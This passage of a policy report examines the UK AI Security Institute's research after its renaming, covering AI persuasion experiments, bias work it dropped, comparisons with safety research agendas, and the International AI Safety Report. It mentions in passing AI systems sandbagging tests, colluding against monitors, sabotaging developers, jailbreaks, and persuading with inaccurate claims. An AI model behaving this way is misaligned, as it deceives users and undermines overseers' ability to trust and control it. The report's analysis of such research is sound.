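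None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, though both could well come up in a project on courts or public services. Misinformation and privacy each have at least two projects.

The renamed institute announced these awards, but they are weak evidence of what it wanted, because applications closed in November 2024 and the government had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, two weeks before the renaming. What happened to the other £4.5 million would be stronger evidence. By the end of October 2026, the institute had not announced a second phase on its blog.

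### What makes a chatbot persuasive

After the renaming, the institute divided its research on society between two teams. The societal resilience team studies how organisations and the public are adopting AI, using data, interviews and field observation. The human influence team mostly runs experiments on how AI systems affect individuals, and has run the institute's largest studies of people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points therefore means that a group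 averaged 60 when it would otherwise have averaged 50.

Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.4 points on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

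Larger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This helped a small model that anyone can download go from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not keep this ability away from a small group with a cause to promote.

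The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* warned against concluding that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Accuracy may instead fall because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of reliable ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026), compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

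| Who tried to persuade | Average effect, in points |
|---|---:|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13–14 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length had a clearer effect and removed its lead over the coached debaters. Its normal messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

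This suggests that AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. If listeners can't spot the errors, the companies that build and deploy these systems are responsible for preventing them.

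The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to such systems. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger, and a political campaign would struggle to get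 that much attention from most voters.

### Voters, companions and agents

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 added findings on what people do with AI outside experiments. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In two randomised trials, researchers compared people who looked up political issues using a chatbot with people who searched the internet. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

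This does not contradict the persuasion experiments, which measured how far people's opinions moved, whereas the trials tested whether people came to believe true statements. Someone can learn accurate facts from a chatbot and still be persuaded to take one side, so the result is reassuring about knowledge but not about influence. AISI also acknowledged that other researchers had found more misinformation than it did.

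In a separate survey of 2,028 people, a sample designed to match the British population, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. AISI also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions. Users normally wrote about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some had been losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

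The survey gives a reasonable estimate of how common the habit is, but the forum is weak evidence of how often it does harm, because its members are likely to be unusually attached to AI companions and those who were upset had the most reason to post. AISI had also run large randomised trials that could show what effects contact with AI causes, but the Trends Report gave no results from them on emotional dependence.

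AI agents can also affect people who never chose to use them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) looked for early signs of this in the tools that developers publish for agents, which might let an agent read a calendar, send an email or make a payment. Stein classified 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used download figures for about a quarter of them to estimate which were popular.

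Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the 16 months, tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these did work of moderate importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. If many agents withdrew money from banks at once, they could in theory cause a bank run. Stein noted that such dangers had not yet appeared, and tried out the monitoring method with Britain's financial authorities.

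Downloads are an imperfect measure because developers may never use the tools they download, and Stein could not count the private tools that companies build. But public tools can give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

### Which subjects disappeared

The institute continued this research in 2026, according to its list of blog posts. It published work on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear) and a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. The table compares what the institute planned or did before February 2025 with what it did afterwards.

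| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Two published experiments | No announced study | Dropped |
| Tools to find bias in training data | Proposed in 2023 | No announced tool | Dropped |
| Misinformation | Test of a fake social media profile; grant topic | Grants; study of voters; fact-checking of persuasive AI | Kept under other names |
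| Persuasion | Planned | Large experiments on opinions and donations | Widened |
| Psychological effects | Planned | Research on emotional support and sycophancy | Widened |
| Privacy | Planned | Grants; joint tests for leaks of sensitive information | Mostly left to partners |
| Work and jobs | Grant topic | Grants; pilot study of productivity | Small but continuing |
| Everyday use of AI | Planned | Surveys; monitoring of agent tools | Widened |

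Misinformation is the clearest example of a subject that was relabelled. Before the Bletchley summit, the institute had a model invent a convincing social media persona that could have spread false stories, and treated this as a form of misuse. It later studied false claims as part of its research on persuasion and voters. The institute also replaced the label "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its website in February 2025, but still used "Societal impacts" as a heading in the Trends Report ten months later.

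There is good but not conclusive evidence that the institute dropped its work on bias. None of the titles or summaries on its blog mentions bias, discrimination or fairness, but that was also true before the renaming, when the two bias experiments appeared in a post called "Our approach to evaluations". A later experiment could also appear in a post whose title and summary don't mention it. However, a hidden programme is unlikely, because the lack of any mention is consistent with what Kyle told Parliament and with the agenda.

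The critics were therefore right that AISI had dropped bias, but mostly wrong to expect wider cuts, because research on how AI affects people's opinions and feelings grew. The Ada Lovelace Institute's concern about inequality and the environment has more support. The career experiment was AISI's only published test of how AI treats people of different social classes. In the Trends Report, AISI chose to study effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

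### Why resilience is different from fairness

The societal risks in the agenda are about whether society as a whole can cope. Besides overreliance, interacting agents and jobs, they include failures in critical infrastructure, unreliable outputs that endanger health, and floods of AI-generated content. All of these could hurt poor people or minorities badly, but the list doesn't cover fairness, which is about whether some people get worse treatment than others in the same position.

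Suppose banks use an AI model to decide on loans. It approves 800 of 1,000 qualified applicants from one group and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. A researcher who tracked only the total would see a 70% approval rate. They would have to compare the two groups to see the discrimination.

Conversely, if the model treated both groups equally but every bank depended on it, one fault could stop lending across the country, and a test for bias would not reveal that danger. The two kinds of research therefore need different data. To study resilience, researchers measure how many organisations rely on a system and estimate what would happen if it failed. To study fairness, they change one fact about a person, such as their parents' jobs, and see whether the system's answer changes.

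The subjects do overlap. AISI says its societal resilience team concentrates on parts of life where people may meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Benefit claimants and job applicants fit that description, and they are the kind of people bias in AI is most likely to hurt. Overreliance also makes bias worse, since an official who trusts a system too much is less likely to question an unfair recommendation.

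The institute's researchers also know how to compare groups, a skill they could apply to bias if the institute chose to study it. In the 2026 persuasion study, they checked 49 subgroups of participants and found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Who should test frontier models for bias

There is a reasonable case for leaving fairness to others. In 2023 the UK government already wanted the institute to avoid duplicating others' work and to do research that universities and companies could not or did not do. The institute's work on societal impacts was meant to build on that of bodies such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

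Whether a difference in treatment is unfair also depends on the context. It may be reasonable for a model to take a person's sex into account when it discusses heart disease, but not when it ranks job applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Britain, is better placed than a team of AI researchers to judge such cases.

Tests for bias also rarely need secret government information. A university could repeat the career experiment with an ordinary chatbot account, whereas testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon takes sensitive knowledge and tight security. If the institute can't do both, it makes sense for it to do the work that nobody else can.

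The first argument on the other side is that the institute can often test a model earlier, when the developer can still change it easily. A university that tests a chatbot after its release may find bias when millions of people are already using it. The companies promised early access to the government's own testers, but not to the other bodies named in the 2023 plan.

An employer or a school can check how a model behaves in its own setting, but it usually can't retrain the model. A fault in the model may affect thousands of organisations, and each has to discover it separately. Kyle's two programmes on fairness and assurance were meant for such organisations. He did not name a body to test frontier models for bias before release, and the department he put in charge of the problem no longer exists.

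Kyle's main objection, that scientists should not make political judgements, applies to only part of the work. Scientists can find that a model recommends diplomacy to 93% of one group and 13% of another without making such a judgement, though deciding whether the difference amounts to discrimination may require one. The institute already separates these tasks when it measures how well a model can break into a network and leaves ministers and companies to decide what risk is acceptable.

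The institute could do the same for bias by measuring differences and passing the results to the equality regulator. This would take time from other tests, since its automated testing of a new model has lasted only a week or two. But an automated set of paired questions, like those in the career experiment, would be among the quicker tests to run.

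## How the agenda compares with the safety community's lists of open problems

AI safety researchers often publish lists of unsolved problems to attract newcomers and to tell funders what needs money. Several came out in early 2025, around the same time as the institute's research agenda. These lists were written independently of British ministers, so comparing them with the agenda can show whether the renamed institute had moved away from the rest of the field.

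### Who wrote the lists

The broadest list is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), dated 8 May, two days after the agenda. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it at a conference in Singapore on 26 April, and participants commented on several further drafts. It is meant for policymakers as well as scientists, but it covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, not policy research.

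Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, is for outside researchers who want to do work that AI developers would find useful. The company asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important. It called the result a "tasting menu" rather than a complete list, and said it lacked the capacity to work on many of the problems itself.

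Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published two calls for proposals. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Stars marked the funder's favourite areas, and daggers marked those where it would be hard to convince. The *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations covered better tests and better access for outside testers.

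Google DeepMind's list is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes it as the company's public alignment agenda.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is by Usman Anwar and colleagues, including David Krueger, who had helped plan the taskforce's research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, covers the technical tools people need to govern AI. The Singapore committee drew on both lists and on DeepMind's paper, so the table does not give them separate columns.

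### Where the lists overlap

| Theme | AISI agenda | Singapore Consensus | Anthropic | Open Philanthropy, both calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Main topic | Main topic | Main topic | Main topic |
| AI that does AI research | Only sabotage and safety research | Named as an ability to test | Research ability in general | First on its list of abilities to test |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate strand, details withheld | Named as an ability to test | Left to secure labs working with governments | Not a named priority |
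| Crime other than cybercrime | Separate strand | In passing | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards and jailbreaks | Main topic | Main topic | Main topic | Main topic |
| Open-weight models | Research objective | Topic | Only through unlearning | Only through unlearning |
| Oversight of stronger systems | Main topic | Topic | Main topic | Part of other topics |
| Control of untrusted systems | Separate strand | Topic | Main topic | Starred |
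| Interpretability | A means to other ends | Topic | Topic | 7 of 21 areas |
| Interaction among AI systems | Objectives within other strands | Topic | Topic | Collusion and hidden messages |
| Effects on society | Separate strand | Topic | Absent | Absent |
| Persuasion and emotional bonds | Separate strand | In passing | Absent | Persuasion as an ability to test |
| Hardware controls | Absent | Topic | Absent | Only for checking audits |
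| Verifying international agreements | Absent | In passing | Absent | Absent |
| Welfare of AI systems | Absent | A hint | Absent | Absent |
| Fairness | Absent | Inequality, in passing | Absent | Absent |

All four columns include capability testing, safeguards and the control of AI systems that might work against their operators. There is no gap in control and oversight, where one should appear if adopting the word "security" had moved the institute away from the safety community.

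However, groups that study the same topic can be interested in different parts of it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its developer's rules. The institute's safeguards team mostly studies people who jailbreak models on purpose. Open Philanthropy wrote in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, that it cared more about inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident.

Debate between AI systems is another example. The institute wants to prove that honesty wins in a well-designed debate. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to play the role of AI systems secretly trying to sabotage their developers, to test whether debate and similar methods would stop them.

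The institute and the Singapore committee address open-weight models directly. Anthropic and Open Philanthropy approach them only through unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. Both said further training should not bring the knowledge back, and both acknowledged that existing methods fell well short of that standard. According to the Singapore Consensus, a few dozen steps of training on harmful data could often undo the best protections.

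The agenda is also broader than the two lists from safety organisations. It covers fraud, overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to chatbots, which neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy included.

The agenda looks narrow on AI that helps build stronger AI. Open Philanthropy put this first among the abilities it wanted to test, arguing that such systems could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to adapt. It also expected AI to become good at AI research before other sciences, because experiments give quick feedback and need little physical work. It thought progress there would therefore be an early warning for fields such as biology. The institute had planned such tests in 2023 and has since returned to the subject, so its absence from the 2025 document probably doesn't reflect a considered judgement.

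### What the agenda treats lightly or omits

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, made up a third of the areas on Open Philanthropy's list, and DeepMind had a team for it. The institute treated it as a tool, for instance to detect when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

The institute's choice is defensible. Open Philanthropy itself acknowledged that interpretability had found few practical uses and had seldom beaten methods based only on a model's behaviour. A small government team could reasonably wait for others to develop the tools. The institute's blog has since added a category for model transparency.

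The agenda is harder to defend on how AI systems interact, a subject it divides among several teams instead of giving it a strand of its own. The elicitation team planned to study how several agents coordinate, mainly to learn how much they can do. Other teams were to look at markets that become unstable because many agents trade in them, and at agents that might collude against a monitor. The subject deserves attention because, as Anthropic explained, a group of AI systems can fail through poor coordination even if each of them is aligned with human values. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive safely among human drivers but may not be safe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently, and adds that such failures are hard to produce in a laboratory. The institute saw a version of the problem in July 2026, when an agent in one of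 its own tests left public messages for others and later agents used them.

Hardware governance means using computer chips to see or limit what people do with AI. A chip might report what kind of job it is running, or block unauthorised jobs. The Singapore Consensus suggests that such chips could help countries check whether others are keeping to an international agreement, and it describes the main obstacle as engineering.

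The agenda contains nothing on verifying compliance with shared protocols, although getting companies and other countries to follow them is one of the institute's three routes to impact. A protocol is less useful if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Other parts of the British government may be working on verification, but the agenda does not mention any such work.

The institute also deliberately passed over research on systems with a mathematical guarantee that they meet their specification, which the Singapore Consensus covers in one section. AISI wrote in its alignment agenda that full formal verification might be too hard to achieve in practice, and chose weaker guarantees supported by experiments. Another British public body, ARIA, was already funding research on stronger guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme.

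None of the lists includes the welfare of AI systems as a research topic. The Singapore Consensus comes closest, with a remark that institutions may have to adapt if people come to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities.

Fairness is almost as rare in these lists. The Singapore Consensus mentions inequality among the effects that field tests should measure, and discusses how an AI system should act when people want different things from it, but it has no section on discrimination. Peter Kyle had ruled out work on bias at the institute, which remains a good explanation for its absence from the agenda. But Anthropic and Open Philanthropy also omitted bias, without any instruction from him. The institute had hired many people from the same community, and they might have left it out even if he had said nothing.

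Anthropic wrote its list to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life, and Open Philanthropy limited its call on evaluations to risks on an enormous scale. A biased loan decision would not qualify under either, however many people it affected, so leaving bias out does not mean that the community had studied it and judged it unimportant.

### Why a government's list differs

The institute withholds its plans for chemical and biological research, and Anthropic's list helps explain why. Anthropic invited outsiders to improve many kinds of capability test, but wrote that tests related to weapons belonged in secure laboratories that coordinate with governments. Because the institute is part of the state, it cannot leave this subject to the state as a company or charity can. Readers who judge importance by the number of published questions will underestimate this part of the institute's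 work.

The institute also has a national remit. Its criminal misuse team looks for ways AI could harm people in Britain, and its societal resilience team wants to know how ready Britain is for AI in critical services. The Singapore committee wrote for competing countries and companies, so it marked "areas of mutual interest", where rivals might gain by sharing what they know. It compared these rivals to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The institute plans to inform Britain's allies and many other governments, but its agenda marks no such areas and does not discuss which findings a rival should have.

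The institute also had access that let it do work most universities could not. It could further train some companies' private models to see what they were capable of, and it had tested early versions of a safeguard Anthropic was developing. It built practice environments that closely imitate the code and infrastructure of leading developers, to test ways of controlling AI systems inside them.

People without such access treat how to get it as a research problem. Open Philanthropy asked how much an auditor needs to know about a model's training, and whether a developer could prove the result of a test without handing over the model. The Singapore Consensus describes an ideal in which the evaluator can't see the model's internal parameters and the developer can't see the exact tests.

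The agenda has no strand on access to companies' models, even though the taskforce had worked with OpenMined, whose methods for private testing Open Philanthropy recommended. The institute may have left the subject out because it already had the access others were asking for. But this was risky, because companies could withdraw that access, and Open Philanthropy expected access to become harder for everybody as developers tightened security.

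Finally, the institute can take its results straight to officials. Its criminal misuse team planned to share findings that would help the police decide where to put their resources. The other lists mainly address people who might do or fund the research, and the Singapore committee could only hope that policymakers would read its work.

### One problem in four versions

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks. All of these lists would allow that it might be able to do more, but the reasons for wanting a better estimate differ from list to list.

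Anthropic asked, "How do we measure how capable AI systems are?" It was concerned that experts disagreed even about existing systems, and it wanted to give society a common set of facts. Models quickly reached the top score on difficult tests, yet they often affected the world less than those scores suggested. The 30 tasks should therefore be judged by whether performance on them predicts anything outside the test.

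Open Philanthropy wanted an upper bound on what an AI agent could do within a given budget. It was interested in "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to act, perhaps by pausing training, once a model passes some threshold. If the threshold is 35 tasks and a model completes 30, testers need to know whether better tools or instructions would raise that to 35. It therefore asked how much each kind of improvement adds, and which later improvements should make testers examine a released model again.

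The funder also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger. A model's failure on easy tasks can be reassuring, but its success on them proves little. The funder was looking for tasks that would take leading experts days, so that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could do serious harm.

The Singapore Consensus treats the testing of AI systems as a problem of metrology, the science of measurement. If one laboratory gives a system a score of 30 on a hacking test, another laboratory running the same test should also get 30, and the score should reflect hacking ability rather than skill at taking tests. The paper suggests that more precise measurement could make systems easier to compare and reduce the need for large safety margins. If scores could be wrong by ten points, a cautious regulator who wanted to act before the true score passed 40 would have to act at a measured score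 of 30. If the error were at most two points, the regulator could wait until 38.

AISI had to solve the problem before a particular model came out. It wanted to find the model's "true performance ceiling" on the tasks that mattered most to governments and developers. Otherwise, policymakers might underestimate what AI could do and how soon many people would be able to use it. AISI also hoped to use earlier results to predict a new model's abilities before testing it.

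These purposes call for different answers. A rough estimate that arrives a week before release could be very useful to a minister but useless as an international standard. A standard that takes three years to agree would come too late to help the minister.

### The lists of 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a new focus on societal resilience and autonomous agents, according to the abstract reproduced in *Kavli Affiliate* (2026). Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) mentions a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

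The 2025 edition had a single paragraph on societal resilience, when the institute already had a team working on it. The international list later moved closer to the institute's on this subject. The new attention to agents also makes the agenda's scattered treatment of how agents interact look more dated.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), also from July, uses "AI security", the term in the institute's new name, differently than the institute does. It sets out 18 priorities in four themes: policy foundations, cooperation between government and industry, security engineering, and the governance of AI agents. It aims to secure AI systems themselves, which is close to what the British government meant by "AI security" in 2023. The institute's work on persuasion or jobs would be hard to fit under these priorities.

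*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) names the people who should solve each problem. It assigns the question of whether unlearning lasts, for example, to developers' research and safety teams, academic researchers and safety engineers. It also records whether a problem exists because experts disagree or because AI does not fit established ways of managing risk. The institute wanted its agenda to bring other organisations into the work, and assigning problems in a similar way would have helped them see where they were needed.

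### Scientific agreement or a small circle

One explanation for the overlap is that researchers drew the same conclusions from the same evidence. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy site from the host country's point of view, presents the first Singapore list as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts, including some from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Many of these organisations compete, and the experts do not all share an employer or funder.

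However, the committee set out to collect "points of broad consensus", so a problem that half the participants thought pointless was unlikely to get much space.

The other explanation is that a small group of people wrote, funded and advised on most of the lists. The lists' acknowledgements, footnotes and references contain a lot of evidence for this.

The Singapore Consensus drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 earlier sets of priorities, including one the institute wrote for its Challenge Fund. Overlap between the Consensus and the agenda may therefore partly reflect the institute's own influence. Three of the institute's staff, Freya Hempleman, Tammy Masterson and Martin Soto, contributed to the Consensus. So did Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was DSIT's only frontier AI researcher when the taskforce began, and Rumman Chowdhury, who once led the taskforce's work on society. Bengio,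 who helped draft the Consensus, had sat on the taskforce's first advisory board.

Open Philanthropy took four of the questions in its call for proposals on evaluations from a list the institute had written for academics. It thanked Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, for comments on drafts, and encouraged applicants to use the institute's Inspect software. An earlier Open Philanthropy programme had funded two sets of test tasks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, which the institute used in its pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Open Philanthropy later changed its name and, under the new one, funded Irving's nonprofit.

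The research on debate comes from an even smaller group of people. Irving wrote the original 2018 paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Christiano became an adviser to the taskforce, and Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. AISI's examples of other research programmes that aim at something like honesty were Bengio's and that of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano co-founded.

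Because the same names recur across the lists, four lists with the same item are not four independent judgements. This doesn't make the priorities wrong, and some overlap was to be expected because few people had worked on these problems for long. Influence also ran in both directions, since a private funder used the institute's questions to help decide what to pay for.

Open Philanthropy and AISI disagreed about methods, which is the strongest sign that they were thinking independently. Open Philanthropy preferred thorough experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question, although it expected theory to matter more as AI improved. It discouraged most applicants from proposing entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence because it judged that such work had failed to make clear progress. AISI put more weight on theory. One reader who commented on AISI's alignment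 agenda did not expect debate to work at all, but thought that many of the smaller problems the agenda raised were worth solving.

The small circle explains what the lists leave out better than what they include. There is independent reason to worry about safeguards, for example, because the institute got past those of every system it had tested. No comparable finding shows that discrimination by frontier models is too minor to study. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant as a ranking of the most important work. AISI warned that its research objectives were only a sample and that its list of risks might change, but not that its staff's backgrounds might have shaped the choice. This omission matters more for a government body than for a private funder, because ministers rely on AISI to tell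 them which risks are serious.

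## The institute as secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and independent experts write it, but the institute has run its secretariat from the start. About 30 governments nominate advisers to the report, so if the institute could steer the text, its influence would reach well beyond Britain.

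### The mandate and the people

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work, first called the "State of Science" report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term international home for the report.

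In 2024 the AI Security Institute described the project's aim as "a shared, international baseline for understanding AI safety" and saw defining red lines as the next step. It therefore wanted to build policy on the findings, although the report itself makes no policy recommendations.

The UK government published the rules in February 2024 in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The government said in its press release that it had drawn on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations. The Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. The detailed rules covered only the first report, and the government planned to review them before later ones. But the credits of the second report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026),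 show much the same division of work.

| Role | Who filled it in the 2026 edition | Say over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Final decision |
| Writers | 33 people, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl | Write it, with full discretion under the Chair |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comment on drafts |
| Senior advisers | 24 researchers | Comment on drafts |
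| Secretariat | Nine people at the institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | Administration and advice to the Chair |

None of the 33 writers gives the institute as an affiliation, though one works at ARIA, another British public body.

Governments choose the panel's members, but many members are not officials. In the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, Japan's nominee was an executive at Sony, and Chile's and India's were academics. Britain's was the chief scientific adviser of DSIT, the department the institute then belonged to.

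### How an edition takes shape

The second edition took about a year. Two advisers helped Bengio prepare it during a planning phase from February to July 2025. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair decides what to cover and appoints the writers, while the secretariat advises on whom to appoint and handles recruitment.

The writers send early drafts to specialists in each subject. A full draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The senior advisers for 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such forecasts. Eighteen companies commented, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses. Thirty civil society organisations also commented, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the renaming a year earlier.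 The writers consider all these comments but don't have to accept them.

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat convenes the panel at least twice for each report, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also meets the Chair regularly and advises on how to make the text useful to policymakers.

Suppose a panel member thinks a chapter overstates the evidence for loss of control. The secretariat passes the objection to Bengio, and together they look for wording the whole panel can accept. If they can't find any, Bengio decides. The member then sees a near-final version and can ask for a dissenting note in a footnote or an appendix. The panel does not vote, and no government has a veto.

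### Five publications in under two years

| Date | Publication | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
| October 2025 | First key update | None |
| November 2025 | Second key update | None |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Delhi |

The government had planned the first full report for the end of 2024, but it came out on 29 January 2025. Within months its writers thought it was out of date. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued that one report a year could not keep up with the field, so they began to publish shorter updates between editions. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio calling the October update "a bridge" to the next full report.

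The February 2026 edition became outdated just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in it that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later the institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, though it failed in most attempts. Hacking differs from ordinary programming, but a minister who relied only on the February text would have had a poor idea of what the institute was seeing by April. No third edition or further key update appears to have followed by early December 2026.

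### The United States drops out

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN supported the interim report, and the OECD joined them for the first full one. The United States was still on the panel in July 2025, when its nominee was a Commerce Department lawyer. The 2026 edition omits the United States but lists the other 29 countries, including China.

Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have refused because of its general attitude to international bodies rather than anything in the text. Distrust of the host is a less likely reason, because the American government kept working with the institute, and the two tested the Chinese model Kimi K3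 together that July.

The report lost little in practice without US government backing. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton still helped write it, and the leading American AI companies still reviewed it. Government backing had never meant agreement with every finding. Each country nominates an adviser who gives technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer accepts even that loose association, which makes it harder to call the report a shared baseline.

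### A narrower range of risks

Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists the manipulation of public opinion, biological and chemical attacks, environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy among the harms covered in the 2025 report, which also dealt with bias.

For the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio wrote in his foreword that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN scientific panel on AI. He said the change followed "extensive consultation" but did not name those consulted.

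The table compares the new range with the agenda that the institute had published nine months earlier.

| Subject | 2026 report | Institute's 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Section | Criminal misuse |
| Influence and manipulation | Section | Human influence |
| Cyberattacks | Section | Cyber misuse |
| Biological and chemical risks | Section | Dual-use science |
| Unreliable systems | Section | Minor part of societal resilience |
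| Loss of control | Section | Autonomous systems, control and alignment |
| Effects on jobs | Section | Minor part of societal resilience |
| Human autonomy | Section | Overreliance and emotional bonds, under two teams |
| Bias | Dropped after 2025 | Absent |
| Privacy | Dropped after 2025 | Absent |
| Environmental effects | Dropped after 2025 | Absent |
| Copyright | Dropped after 2025 | Absent |

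The first full report is good evidence that the secretariat did not decide what it covered. The report discussed both bias and the environment, although the institute had already shifted its attention away from bias and had never researched the environment. Michael Birtwistle could cite the report in arguing against the institute's renaming.

The second report gives much weaker evidence. All eight of its risks appear somewhere in the institute's agenda, and the four subjects the report dropped do not. It has a chapter on "building societal resilience", the institute's own term. Planning for the report also began in February 2025, the month the institute was renamed.

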